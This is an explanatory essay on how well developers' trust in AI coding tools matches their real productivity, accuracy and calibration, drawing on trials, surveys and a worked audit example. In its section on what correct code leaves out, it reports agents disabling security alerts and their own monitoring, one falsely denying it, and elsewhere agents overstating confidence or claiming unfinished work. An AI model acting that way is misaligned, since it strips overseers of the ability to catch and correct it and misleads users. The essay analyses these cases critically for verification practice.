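The slowdown estimate is now out of date, and it was never very precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers' mistaken belief may be the more lasting result. They knew their projects well and had just done the work, yet on average they thought the tools had sped them up. Their impressions would have been a poor basis for deciding how much to rely on the tools.

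METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both intervals include no effect (38% less to 9% more, and 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

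Leaving out a few such tasks can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20. If she leaves out the tenth task, the trial will show no time saved. One participant described avoiding tasks like the tenth, with almost exactly those times. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence of how much AI now helped, and began to redesign the study.

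Other trials had already found gains. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which developers finished a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster with an AI assistant. It also describes three field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed about 26% more tasks, with less experienced developers gaining the most. These results can all be true, because AI was more useful to someone writing a small program from scratch than to someone who already knew their way around a project they had maintained for years.

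*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), the largest study here of more recent tools, comes from Microsoft and followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers for about four months. Those who took up Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged roughly 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to the code) than they otherwise would have. The engineers chose whether to use the agents, so other differences between adopters and non-adopters may explain some of the increase. Most already had older AI tools, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents, not from AI as a whole.

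A rise in merged changes doesn't necessarily mean an equal rise in useful software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) summarises research by Demirer and colleagues in which AI tools increased commits, the individual changes that developers save, more than they increased finished projects and releases. The engineers in the robotics experiment, who had little experience with agents, didn't finish more tasks, work faster or produce better functions when they used one. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund reviewed the research and counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. They found that results were more often positive when they were based on people's opinions than on objective measurements or statistical tests.

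Opinions of AI coding tools are still more favorable than the measurements support. In informal votes in October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which had spent about 11 weeks examining the company's data, called the votes very weak evidence. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as before. Work done and progress in model abilities are different quantities, so the staff may be less wrong than the gap between the estimates suggests, but their estimate is a poor basis for deciding how much to rely on the tool.

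Efficiency also depends on what the tools cost. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. That could be worthwhile for people who train frontier models, but few software teams would save enough hours to recover the expense. The tools may also leave people with a weaker understanding of their code, as the Offloading Score experiment hinted, and this may not show up until someone has to fix it.

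### When automatic checks justify heavy reliance

Agents are well suited to rewriting an existing program because the old version shows what the new one should do. A developer can run both versions on as many of the same inputs as she likes and compare the results, without reading most of the new code.

The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes several such projects. In one, a team used agents to rebuild STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that matches fragments of genetic material to their places in a genome. The team ran both versions on 10,000 short fragments from yeast. The two versions agreed on 99.8% of the fragments read from one end and 99.9% of those read from both ends, matching in location and several other details. Another project combined 15 quality-control tools in one program and cut the running time on a large dataset from more than 15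 hours to about 15 minutes.

Relying on an agent for thousands of lines that no one has read closely would be reckless in most settings, but it was reasonable in these projects because the check was easy to run and largely independent of the agent. STAR's developers wrote the check years earlier, so it is unlikely to share the agent's mistakes.

*An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, from The Decoder, reports on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents have to recreate a program without seeing its source code, and hidden tests compare the outputs. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. The researchers thought the same work would take a human engineer between two and 17 weeks. No model could rebuild any of the largest programs at the time. The failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests, so a developer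 who tried only a few commands might well have mistaken a failure for a success.

In June an agent could do weeks of work, yet in October OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of tasks lasting two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour tasks with clear-cut answers that a machine can mark, and that ordinary work is messier. That probably explains much of the difference. An agent with an answer key can keep correcting itself until its outputs match, but an engineer who asks for better serving code may not be able to write down what "better" means.

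A new program that matches the old one can still be wrong, because it will reproduce the old one's bugs wherever the tests reach them. Agreement on yeast DNA is also weaker evidence of how the program will handle human DNA, which is far longer and more repetitive. The Decoder reports that agents in these projects couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct. *The Customer Is the Builder* mentions a physicist who found an invalid calculation in an agent's code that had passed its numerical tests. The physicist knew what the answer should mean, which comparing outputs would not have revealed.

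### Whether a model knows when its code is wrong

Developers could save much of this checking if an agent's stated confidence told them which code to examine. Researchers test this by comparing confidence with results. They sort answers into groups by stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share correct − average stated confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches. It gives 60 of them 90% confidence, and 36 of those (60%) are correct. It gives the other 40 patches 60% confidence, and 20 of those (50%) are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30 and 10 percentage points, so the error is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10, or 22 percentage points.

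As in the customs example, an agent could avoid calibration error by giving every patch the same confidence, so researchers often report the Brier score too. This score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct patch counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. A wrong patch with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, while a correct one adds only 0.01. An agent can get a very low score only by giving high confidence to correct patches and low confidence to wrong ones.

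Spiess, Gros and colleagues tested earlier code models in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2025) and found that they were not well calibrated without further adjustment. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked coding agents to estimate the chance of success before and after the work. In one example, an agent gave a fix a 72% chance of success before writing any code, and another raised the estimate to 78% halfway through because the first "knows exactly what code to add". Agents built on GPT-5.2 Codex, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 35%, 27% and 22% of the study's tasks, respectively. All of them overestimated their chances, even when the researchers told them to review the finished work as a critic would.

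Those models are several versions old, and newer ones may do better. The result also depends on how hard the tasks are. An agent that always reported 75% confidence would have looked well calibrated on SWE-bench Verified, where the best agents resolved more than 70% of issues by late 2025. The same agent would have been 48 points too confident on tasks where it succeeded 27% of the time. Developers therefore need to know whether an agent's confidence falls when the work gets harder, which a single average can't show.

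A team can partly correct a misleading confidence score if it keeps records of which patches were right. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) lists several methods that do this without retraining the model. One method, Platt scaling, fits a curve that converts stated confidence into the success rate the team has observed. The curve has much the same form as the equation Li and Steyvers used to describe people learning to read an overconfident AI. Software can apply the correction immediately, but someone still has to check which past patches were right, and the records become less useful when the model changes.

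Confidence that code is secure is a separate problem from confidence that it works. The same study notes that most earlier research tested whether a model's confidence matched whether its code worked, and left out security. It also notes that developers are more likely to accept insecure code when the model expresses high confidence in it. An agent's 95% confidence that an importer works may be justified, but a developer could be wrong to assume that it also covers the risk of an archive writing files outside its folder.

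### What correct code leaves out

The discussion so far concerns performance, one of Lee and See's three bases of trust. Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed on October 20, 2026 show why the other two, process and purpose, matter for agents that can change the systems around them.

In the first case, on October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. Earlier, while searching old messages on the workplace chat service Slack, it had been told not to send any. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agent treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the company's security team. In the second case, which OpenAI found on October 6, a GPT-6 Astra agent was moving a program to match an existing one. It removed its own monitoring because the existing program had none, then told the user it had not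 removed it.

The second agent may have written good code. If its team had compared the new program's outputs with the reference program's, as the STAR team did, the new program could have passed. Removing the monitor might even have helped it pass, since that made the two programs more alike. The user wanted a matching program and presumably the monitor too, but had asked only for the matching program.

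OpenAI says both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. It suggests the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning too much determination to finish the task, but admits it has no satisfying explanation. OpenAI is also investigating whether the models tend to evade monitoring, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

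The two explanations call for different responses. If the agents only took their instructions too literally, clearer instructions and tighter permissions should prevent most repeats, and tests would be a fair guide to how an agent behaves at work. If the agents tend to avoid oversight, good behaviour under observation would be weaker evidence, because it might not continue once the monitor was off.

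Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how common such behaviour is, because there is no count of how many tasks agents completed without trouble. The company disclosed these cases, and CNA mentions several others in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI's researchers each run the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per day, so the rate could be tiny. Even a tiny rate would matter if one agent could disable the alerts meant to catch the next one.

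The false denial is easier to act on because other agents have made similar false statements. *AgentSWE* found agents claiming to have completed work when their own records showed otherwise. A developer who asks an agent what it changed is trusting it a second time and should check the list of changed files instead.

*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* proposes that developers, who can't read everything an agent produces, should inspect selected evidence about its decisions, assumptions and doubts. This would work well for checking an agent's process, since a short record of how the agent had interpreted "don't send messages" would have exposed the first problem. But part of the proposal depends on agents reporting their own assumptions and limits accurately, and the GPT-6 Astra agent's report was false, so the evidence needs to come from logs the agent can't edit.

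A team can trust an agent's code while distrusting its judgement about safeguards. With good tests, the team could let the agent rewrite a whole program unsupervised but still require a person to approve any change to monitoring, passwords or the tests themselves.

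## How much developers trust AI coding tools, and whether it fits

Surveys have found that many developers distrust the output of AI coding tools they use every day. Most of these surveys ask about AI tools in general, but the trust a tool deserves varies so much between tasks that general answers can't show whether anyone's trust is calibrated. They can show how opinion has changed, as long as the question and the kind of people answering it stay the same.

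### What Stack Overflow and Google found

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the best-known survey. In its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 33,244 people said how much they "trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their development work. About 33% trusted it and 46% distrusted it.

Many reports give 29% instead of 33%, and Stack Overflow has published both figures. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that trust had fallen from 40% to 29%, while its *AI adoption is accelerating, but trust is declining* used both 29% and 33%. The full results, together with those in its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), resolve the discrepancy.

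| Answer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly trust | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Somewhat trust | 40.3% | 29.6% |
| Somewhat distrust | 22.5% | 26.1% |
| Highly distrust | 7.9% | 19.6% |

The announcement seems to have compared only the people who "somewhat" trusted AI. Adding those who trusted it highly gives 43% in 2024 and 33% in 2025, so 33% is the right figure for 2025.

Even a fall from 43% to 33% probably exaggerates the change, because different kinds of people answered each year. In 2024, about 37,600 respondents used AI tools and 37,302 answered the trust question, which suggests that Stack Overflow asked only users. In 2025, nearly everyone who said whether they used AI tools also answered the trust question, and 21.5% of them were non-users. If none of those non-users trusted AI, about 42% of users did, almost the same as in 2024.

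Stack Overflow's later post *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) puts trust in 2025 at 49% among daily users and 30% among weekly users. Those two groups alone would bring trust among all users to at least 36%, so trust among users probably fell by one to seven points. The rise in high distrust, from 7.9% to 19.6%, is also what one would expect after adding respondents who had decided against the tools.

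Google's DORA research programme, which surveys software professionals about how their teams work, found the opposite change. The share of respondents with little or no trust in AI-generated code fell from 39% in its 2024 report to 30% in 2025, when 90% of respondents used AI at work. The two surveys have different answer options and respondents, so DORA's results don't prove Stack Overflow's wrong, but they are a good reason not to cite the Stack Overflow figures alone as evidence that developers were losing trust.

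In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, published in October, almost half of respondents trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, but only 6.6% were willing to trust it with important decisions, according to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026). These figures aren't comparable with those from earlier surveys, whose question didn't mention verification or importance. Our World in Data points out that respondents are volunteers whom Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own site, blog and mailing list. The survey therefore probably under-represents developers who now ask an AI tool instead of visiting the site.

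### Why people use tools they distrust

It may be sensible for someone to use a tool every day even if they distrust its accuracy. Suppose the customs firm's figures apply to a developer who believes that an agent gets 70% of changes right. She would spend 60 minutes on a change by hand, about 49 if she checks the agent's version, and 185 if she accepts it unread. It makes sense for her to use the agent all day and check everything, even if she reports in a survey that she doesn't trust its accuracy.

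Checking also reduces how much trust a developer needs, because a good test removes much of the uncertainty and vulnerability. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, some philosophers connect trust with not monitoring the other party, which would mean that a developer who reads every line isn't trusting the agent at all.

Low trust and heavy use conflict only when people distrust the code and still don't check it, at least where a mistake would matter.

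### How much checking developers do

Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reports that 96% of them did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct. A careful developer wouldn't fully trust a colleague's code either, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds.

More worryingly, only 48% of respondents said they always checked AI-generated code before committing it (recording it in the project), according to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026). ITPro's headline that nearly half of developers don't check is a misreading, because the other 52% may include people who check nearly every time.

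Some of these developers may also be right to skip the check. In the same survey, 88% used AI for prototypes, which they may soon throw away, and 58% used it for business-critical software. The published figures don't show which code went unchecked, so they can't show how much of the skipping was over-reliance.

Checking AI code can be slow. In Sonar's survey, 38% said it took more effort than checking a colleague's code, and 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers in 2026. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), 58% said they had to spend more time reviewing AI output, and 42% said they had to spend more time correcting or rewriting it. When checks are slow, skipping them is more tempting and sometimes more sensible, as with the customs clerk's slow database.

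Developers who use agents also have to decide whether to approve actions before the agent takes them. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. Of these, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval.

Usage records give a different impression. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step themselves in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching and interrupting. This may reflect better-calibrated trust, since someone who approves a hundred harmless commands a day may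 stop reading them. But the records don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments, or whether the agents that ran without step-by-step approval could have done any damage.

Large companies already depend on agents for much of their code. Libnanews reports that Uber attributed more than 70% of its proposed code changes to agents in August 2026. A one-line fix counts the same as a new feature in this figure, so it doesn't mean that agents did 70% of the work. Uber's engineers also still approve or take over some of the agents' changes.

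### Why acceptance is a poor measure of trust

In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes and colleagues reviewed how researchers in several fields use the word "trust". They found that software engineering articles rarely define it, and that research on AI assistants often equates it with the likelihood of accepting generated code. Researchers use acceptance partly because software companies can easily record whether a developer accepts a suggestion, but not whether she reads it properly. Related fields commonly use established models, which distinguish a person's first impression from trust that develops with use, and appropriate from inappropriate trust.

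Their first objection is that developers may accept suggestions for reasons other than trust, such as a deadline or an easy task, as with other kinds of reliance. Suppose a tool's acceptance rate rises from 25% to 35% in the week before a release. Its maker could announce that trust had grown, even though developers accepted more suggestions only because they were short of time.

The second objection is that the practice can do harm. Even if acceptance measured trust perfectly, a high rate wouldn't show that the trust was appropriate. Generated code can be insecure or hard to maintain, and accepting it can interfere with learning. A company that tries to raise acceptance may encourage people to accept code they should reject. Baltes and colleagues note that some of the work they criticise has co-authors employed by companies with a commercial interest in adoption, including Microsoft, Google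 and Amazon.

That interest doesn't make the data wrong. Acceptance is a reasonable measure of compliance, and it is cheaper and less intrusive than a questionnaire. But it is a mistake to call it trust or to assume that more acceptance is better. Adopting an established trust model doesn't remove the difficulty, because researchers still have to rely on questionnaires, which have the faults described earlier. Measuring both trust and acceptance is the best way to find out how they are related.

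### Trust and acceptance among novice programmers

In *Relationships Between Trust, Compliance, and Performance for Novice Programmers*, Gardella, Bolton and Riggs (2026) measured both and used the results to test Lee and See's cycle of trust, use and performance.

The 27 participants were students in introductory programming courses, 17 at the University of Virginia in 2023 and ten at Virginia State University in 2024. Each completed two 20-minute trials with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types. A trial had up to eight small Python tasks, and students could move to the next task only after their code passed all the tests for the current one. The two highest scorers at each university earned a bonus, so relying on Copilot too much or too little could cost a student the bonus.

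Before and after each trial, students rated Copilot from 0 to 10 on questions adapted from Muir's scale. Software counted how often they accepted Copilot's code by pressing a key or button. Performance was the number of tasks they finished.

Students' trust before a trial did not predict how many suggestions they accepted. For each extra point of trust, they accepted an estimated 1% fewer suggestions, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% fewer to 8% more. Over a four-point difference in trust, the interval runs from a third fewer acceptances to 38% more, so a study of this size could easily have missed a moderate effect.

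Students who accepted more code completed more tasks. Each acceptance was associated with about 2% more completed tasks, so ten more would be associated with about 22% more. Gardella and colleagues take this as a sign that some students underused a tool that was reliable on simple tasks, and they want training to discourage disuse as well as misuse. That is plausible, but completing more tasks could also partly explain the higher number of acceptances, since a student who finishes five tasks sees more suggestions than one who is stuck on the first. Some students also scored well with few acceptances.

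Performance was related to later trust. The fitted model gives

change in trust = 0.17 × tasks completed − 0.46

A student therefore had to finish about three tasks for trust to hold steady. The median student finished two, which implies a fall of 0.12 points. Finishing all eight would raise trust by 0.90 points. The experiment supports this part of Lee and See's cycle most clearly, though the effect is small. Gardella and colleagues suggest that trust may have inertia, so that a good first trial doesn't have its full effect until later.

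Their main explanation for the missing link between trust and acceptance is that students risked little more than their time by accepting code. They could run the tests at once and undo anything that failed, so even someone who distrusted Copilot could try its suggestion. Operators of the pasteurisation plant lacked this protection, because a bad controller affected the plant as soon as they switched it on.

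This explanation fits the survey answers about trusting AI when its work is easy to verify. It also suggests that trust should matter more in work with weak tests or hidden consequences. The experiment didn't include any such work, so the explanation remains untested. A follow-up could give tests to half the participants and check whether trust predicts acceptance only among those without them.

The way the software measured acceptance may also have hidden a relationship. It missed code that students retyped or copied by hand, and it counted code they accepted and then deleted. Gardella and colleagues cite a study of ten developers who kept only about half of the code they accepted.

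The two universities illustrate the objection to using acceptance as a measure of trust. Students at Virginia State rated their trust 1.17 points higher but accepted 58% less code. Anyone who had recorded only acceptance would have wrongly concluded that they trusted the tool less. The comparison can't show why the groups differed, because the students came from different courses and the second group had a newer version of Copilot with a chat panel.

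The results are also limited to beginners working on short exercises with tools from 2023 and 2024. Today's agents write whole features, and developers often have no complete set of tests to run. The experiment relied on natural differences in trust, and a study that deliberately raised or lowered trust might reveal an effect that these differences were too small to show.

### What shapes developers' trust

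Trust in AI output varies only slightly with experience. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 37% of people learning to code trusted AI output, compared with 34% of developers in their first five years of work and 31% of those with more than ten.

The gap is wider when developers compare AI with themselves. In the JetBrains survey, 60% of developers with one or two years of experience thought AI solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. Both groups could be right, because beginners usually write worse code. Lee found the same difference between trust and self-confidence in the pasteurisation experiments. A beginner can therefore have good reason to rely on a tool that an expert should use more selectively.

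But beginners are also less able to see when the tool is wrong. Gardella and colleagues cite research in which students in an earlier computing course trusted AI tools more than students in a later one. In another study they cite, people who wrote more secure code tended to trust the AI less, and people with more security experience used less of its code. It's unclear whether the more experienced people distrusted the tool or felt able to do the work themselves.

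Developers are also more willing to use AI for some tasks than for others. In the 2025 survey, 29% didn't plan to use it for writing code, compared with 59% for committing and reviewing code and 76% for deploying and monitoring software. This order fits the stakes, because a bad deployment reaches customers at once, while a mistake in a draft is easy to correct. But it doesn't show that developers know how often the tools succeed at each task, and they may be avoiding some tasks the tools do well.

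Daily users trust AI coding tools more than weekly users do, but the survey doesn't show why. People who trust a tool may use it more, and people who use it more may learn which requests it handles well. Frequent users may also come to trust a tool because it feels fast, which METR's first trial showed to be a weak basis for trust.

In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 78.7% of respondents considered it important or very important for AI to identify its sources when they evaluated its code or technical answers, according to @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026). With a link to the documentation, a developer can confirm in seconds that a function exists and takes the arguments the agent gave it. But if she doesn't open the link, its presence can make wrong code look reliable.

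Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, sees developers' scepticism as a "critical safeguard", according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*. His company sells products built on human-verified knowledge, so it benefits from that view. Scepticism is a safeguard only when it leads people to check the right things. A developer who doubts everything equally will waste time checking good code and may still miss errors.

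### Showing developers where to look

One way to direct programmers' attention is to highlight the parts of a suggestion that are most likely to be wrong. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of highlighting with 30 programmers. Highlighting the code to which the language model had assigned the lowest probability was no more useful than no highlighting. When the highlights instead marked code that a separate model predicted a programmer would edit, people finished faster and made more targeted edits, and they preferred this kind of highlighting.

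The first version probably failed because a language model's probabilities don't measure correctness. A model may split its probability between two equally good names for a variable, then assign a high probability to a wrong formula. The second version learns from programmers' edits, so it will learn to flag what programmers notice. It may leave a subtle security hole unmarked, and programmers could take the lack of a highlight as a sign that the code is safe.

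Highlighting works better for a ten-line suggestion than for an agent's two-thousand-line change. For large changes, *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* recommends inspecting selected evidence instead of all the code. Suppose an agent moves a project to a new version of a payment library. The reviewer could look for a test covering each incompatible change on the library's published list, check whether the agent altered or deleted any existing tests, and read in full only the code that charges customers. This review might take 20 minutes instead of three hours.

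The list comes from the library's makers, and the record of altered tests comes from the project's history, so neither depends on the agent's summary. The method still misses anything nobody thought to list. A team could test it by planting errors in a few old changes, then comparing how many errors reviewers find using the evidence with how many they find by reading everything.

Teams should judge such aids by how many errors developers catch and how long it takes them, not by whether they trust the tool more afterwards. Baltes and colleagues report that explanations don't consistently raise trust in AI and in many cases lower it. They point out that an explanation should lower trust when it reveals an error.

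### A team audit

A team can check whether its trust in a coding agent is justified without waiting for better surveys. Suppose it has used an agent for three months, mainly to write tests, upgrade libraries and fix concurrency bugs, which occur when simultaneous operations interfere with each other. The counts in this example are invented.

1. Define a failure for each kind of change. A test fails if it still passes when someone deliberately breaks the code it covers. An upgrade fails if it changes how the product behaves. A concurrency fix fails if the bug returns under heavy load.
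2. Draw a random sample of merged changes of each kind, including changes that nobody read. Have an engineer who hasn't seen the agent's summary check them.
3. Find out how many of the changes someone read before the merge. Opening a file for four seconds doesn't count.
4. Before showing anyone the results, ask the developers how many of the next 100 changes of each kind they expect to be correct.
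5. Compare the results with the thresholds for checking and for working by hand.

The results below come from the team's 200 sampled changes. For simplicity, the team uses the customs firm's costs. At those costs, skipping the check is worthwhile when more than 97.0% of changes are correct, and using the tool with checks is better than working manually when more than 58.3% are correct.

| Kind of change | Correct | 95% confidence interval | Merged unread | What the thresholds suggest |
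|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 99 of 100 (99%) | 94.6% to 99.8% | 60% | Probably skip the check, but the evidence is too thin |
| Upgrades | 51 of 60 (85%) | 74% to 92% | 60% | Use the agent and check every change |
| Concurrency fixes | 24 of 40 (60%) | 45% to 74% | 60% | Check every change, or write them by hand |

One failure in 100 tests doesn't establish that the tests are reliable enough to merge unread. The observed success rate of 99% is above the 97.0% threshold, but the result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5.4%, and the threshold allows only 3.0%. The team would need about 190 tests with a single failure before the whole interval for the failure rate fell below 3.0%. Until then, neither choice wastes much time. Checking wastes about 10 minutes per test if the true success rate is 99%, while skipping the check wastes about 12 if it is 94.6%.

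Upgrades are a clearer case, because the whole interval lies between the two thresholds. An upgrade takes an average of 34 minutes if someone checks it and 95 if nobody does. The team should stop merging upgrades without checking them, and more data is unlikely to change that.

For concurrency fixes, the lower threshold falls inside the interval. At 60% correctness, checked use takes 58 minutes and manual work takes 60, so the choice hardly matters. It would matter if a missed concurrency bug took 1,200 minutes to repair instead of 600, which is plausible because such bugs are hard to reproduce. In that case, checked use would save time only above 74.4% correctness, just beyond the top of the interval, and the engineers should write these fixes themselves.

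The developers' reliance has no functional specificity, because they leave 60% of every kind of change unread even though the failure rate ranges from 1% to 40%. If unread changes fail as often as the rest, the 200 changes would take about 209 hours including repairs, compared with 200 hours by hand and 108 if someone checked them all. Missed errors in the 24 unread concurrency fixes would account for 96 of the 209 hours. Even so, the team may well feel that the agent saves time.

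The answers from the fourth step show what to correct. If the developers expect 90 of the next 100 concurrency fixes to be right, they overtrust the agent at that job, and the team should show them the 16 failures. If they expect 60 but still merge fixes without reading them, their trust is accurate, and they are more likely skipping review because of a deadline or a slow review process. In that case, requiring a second engineer to approve each concurrency fix would help more than another warning about AI.

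The audit doesn't cover security, which needs its own tests. The unread changes may be the ones that looked easiest, in which case they will fail less often than the rest. The team can check this by recording failures separately for read and unread changes. When the team switches to a new model, it should check a fresh sample of each kind of change before relying on the old figures, starting with those it has decided to merge unread.
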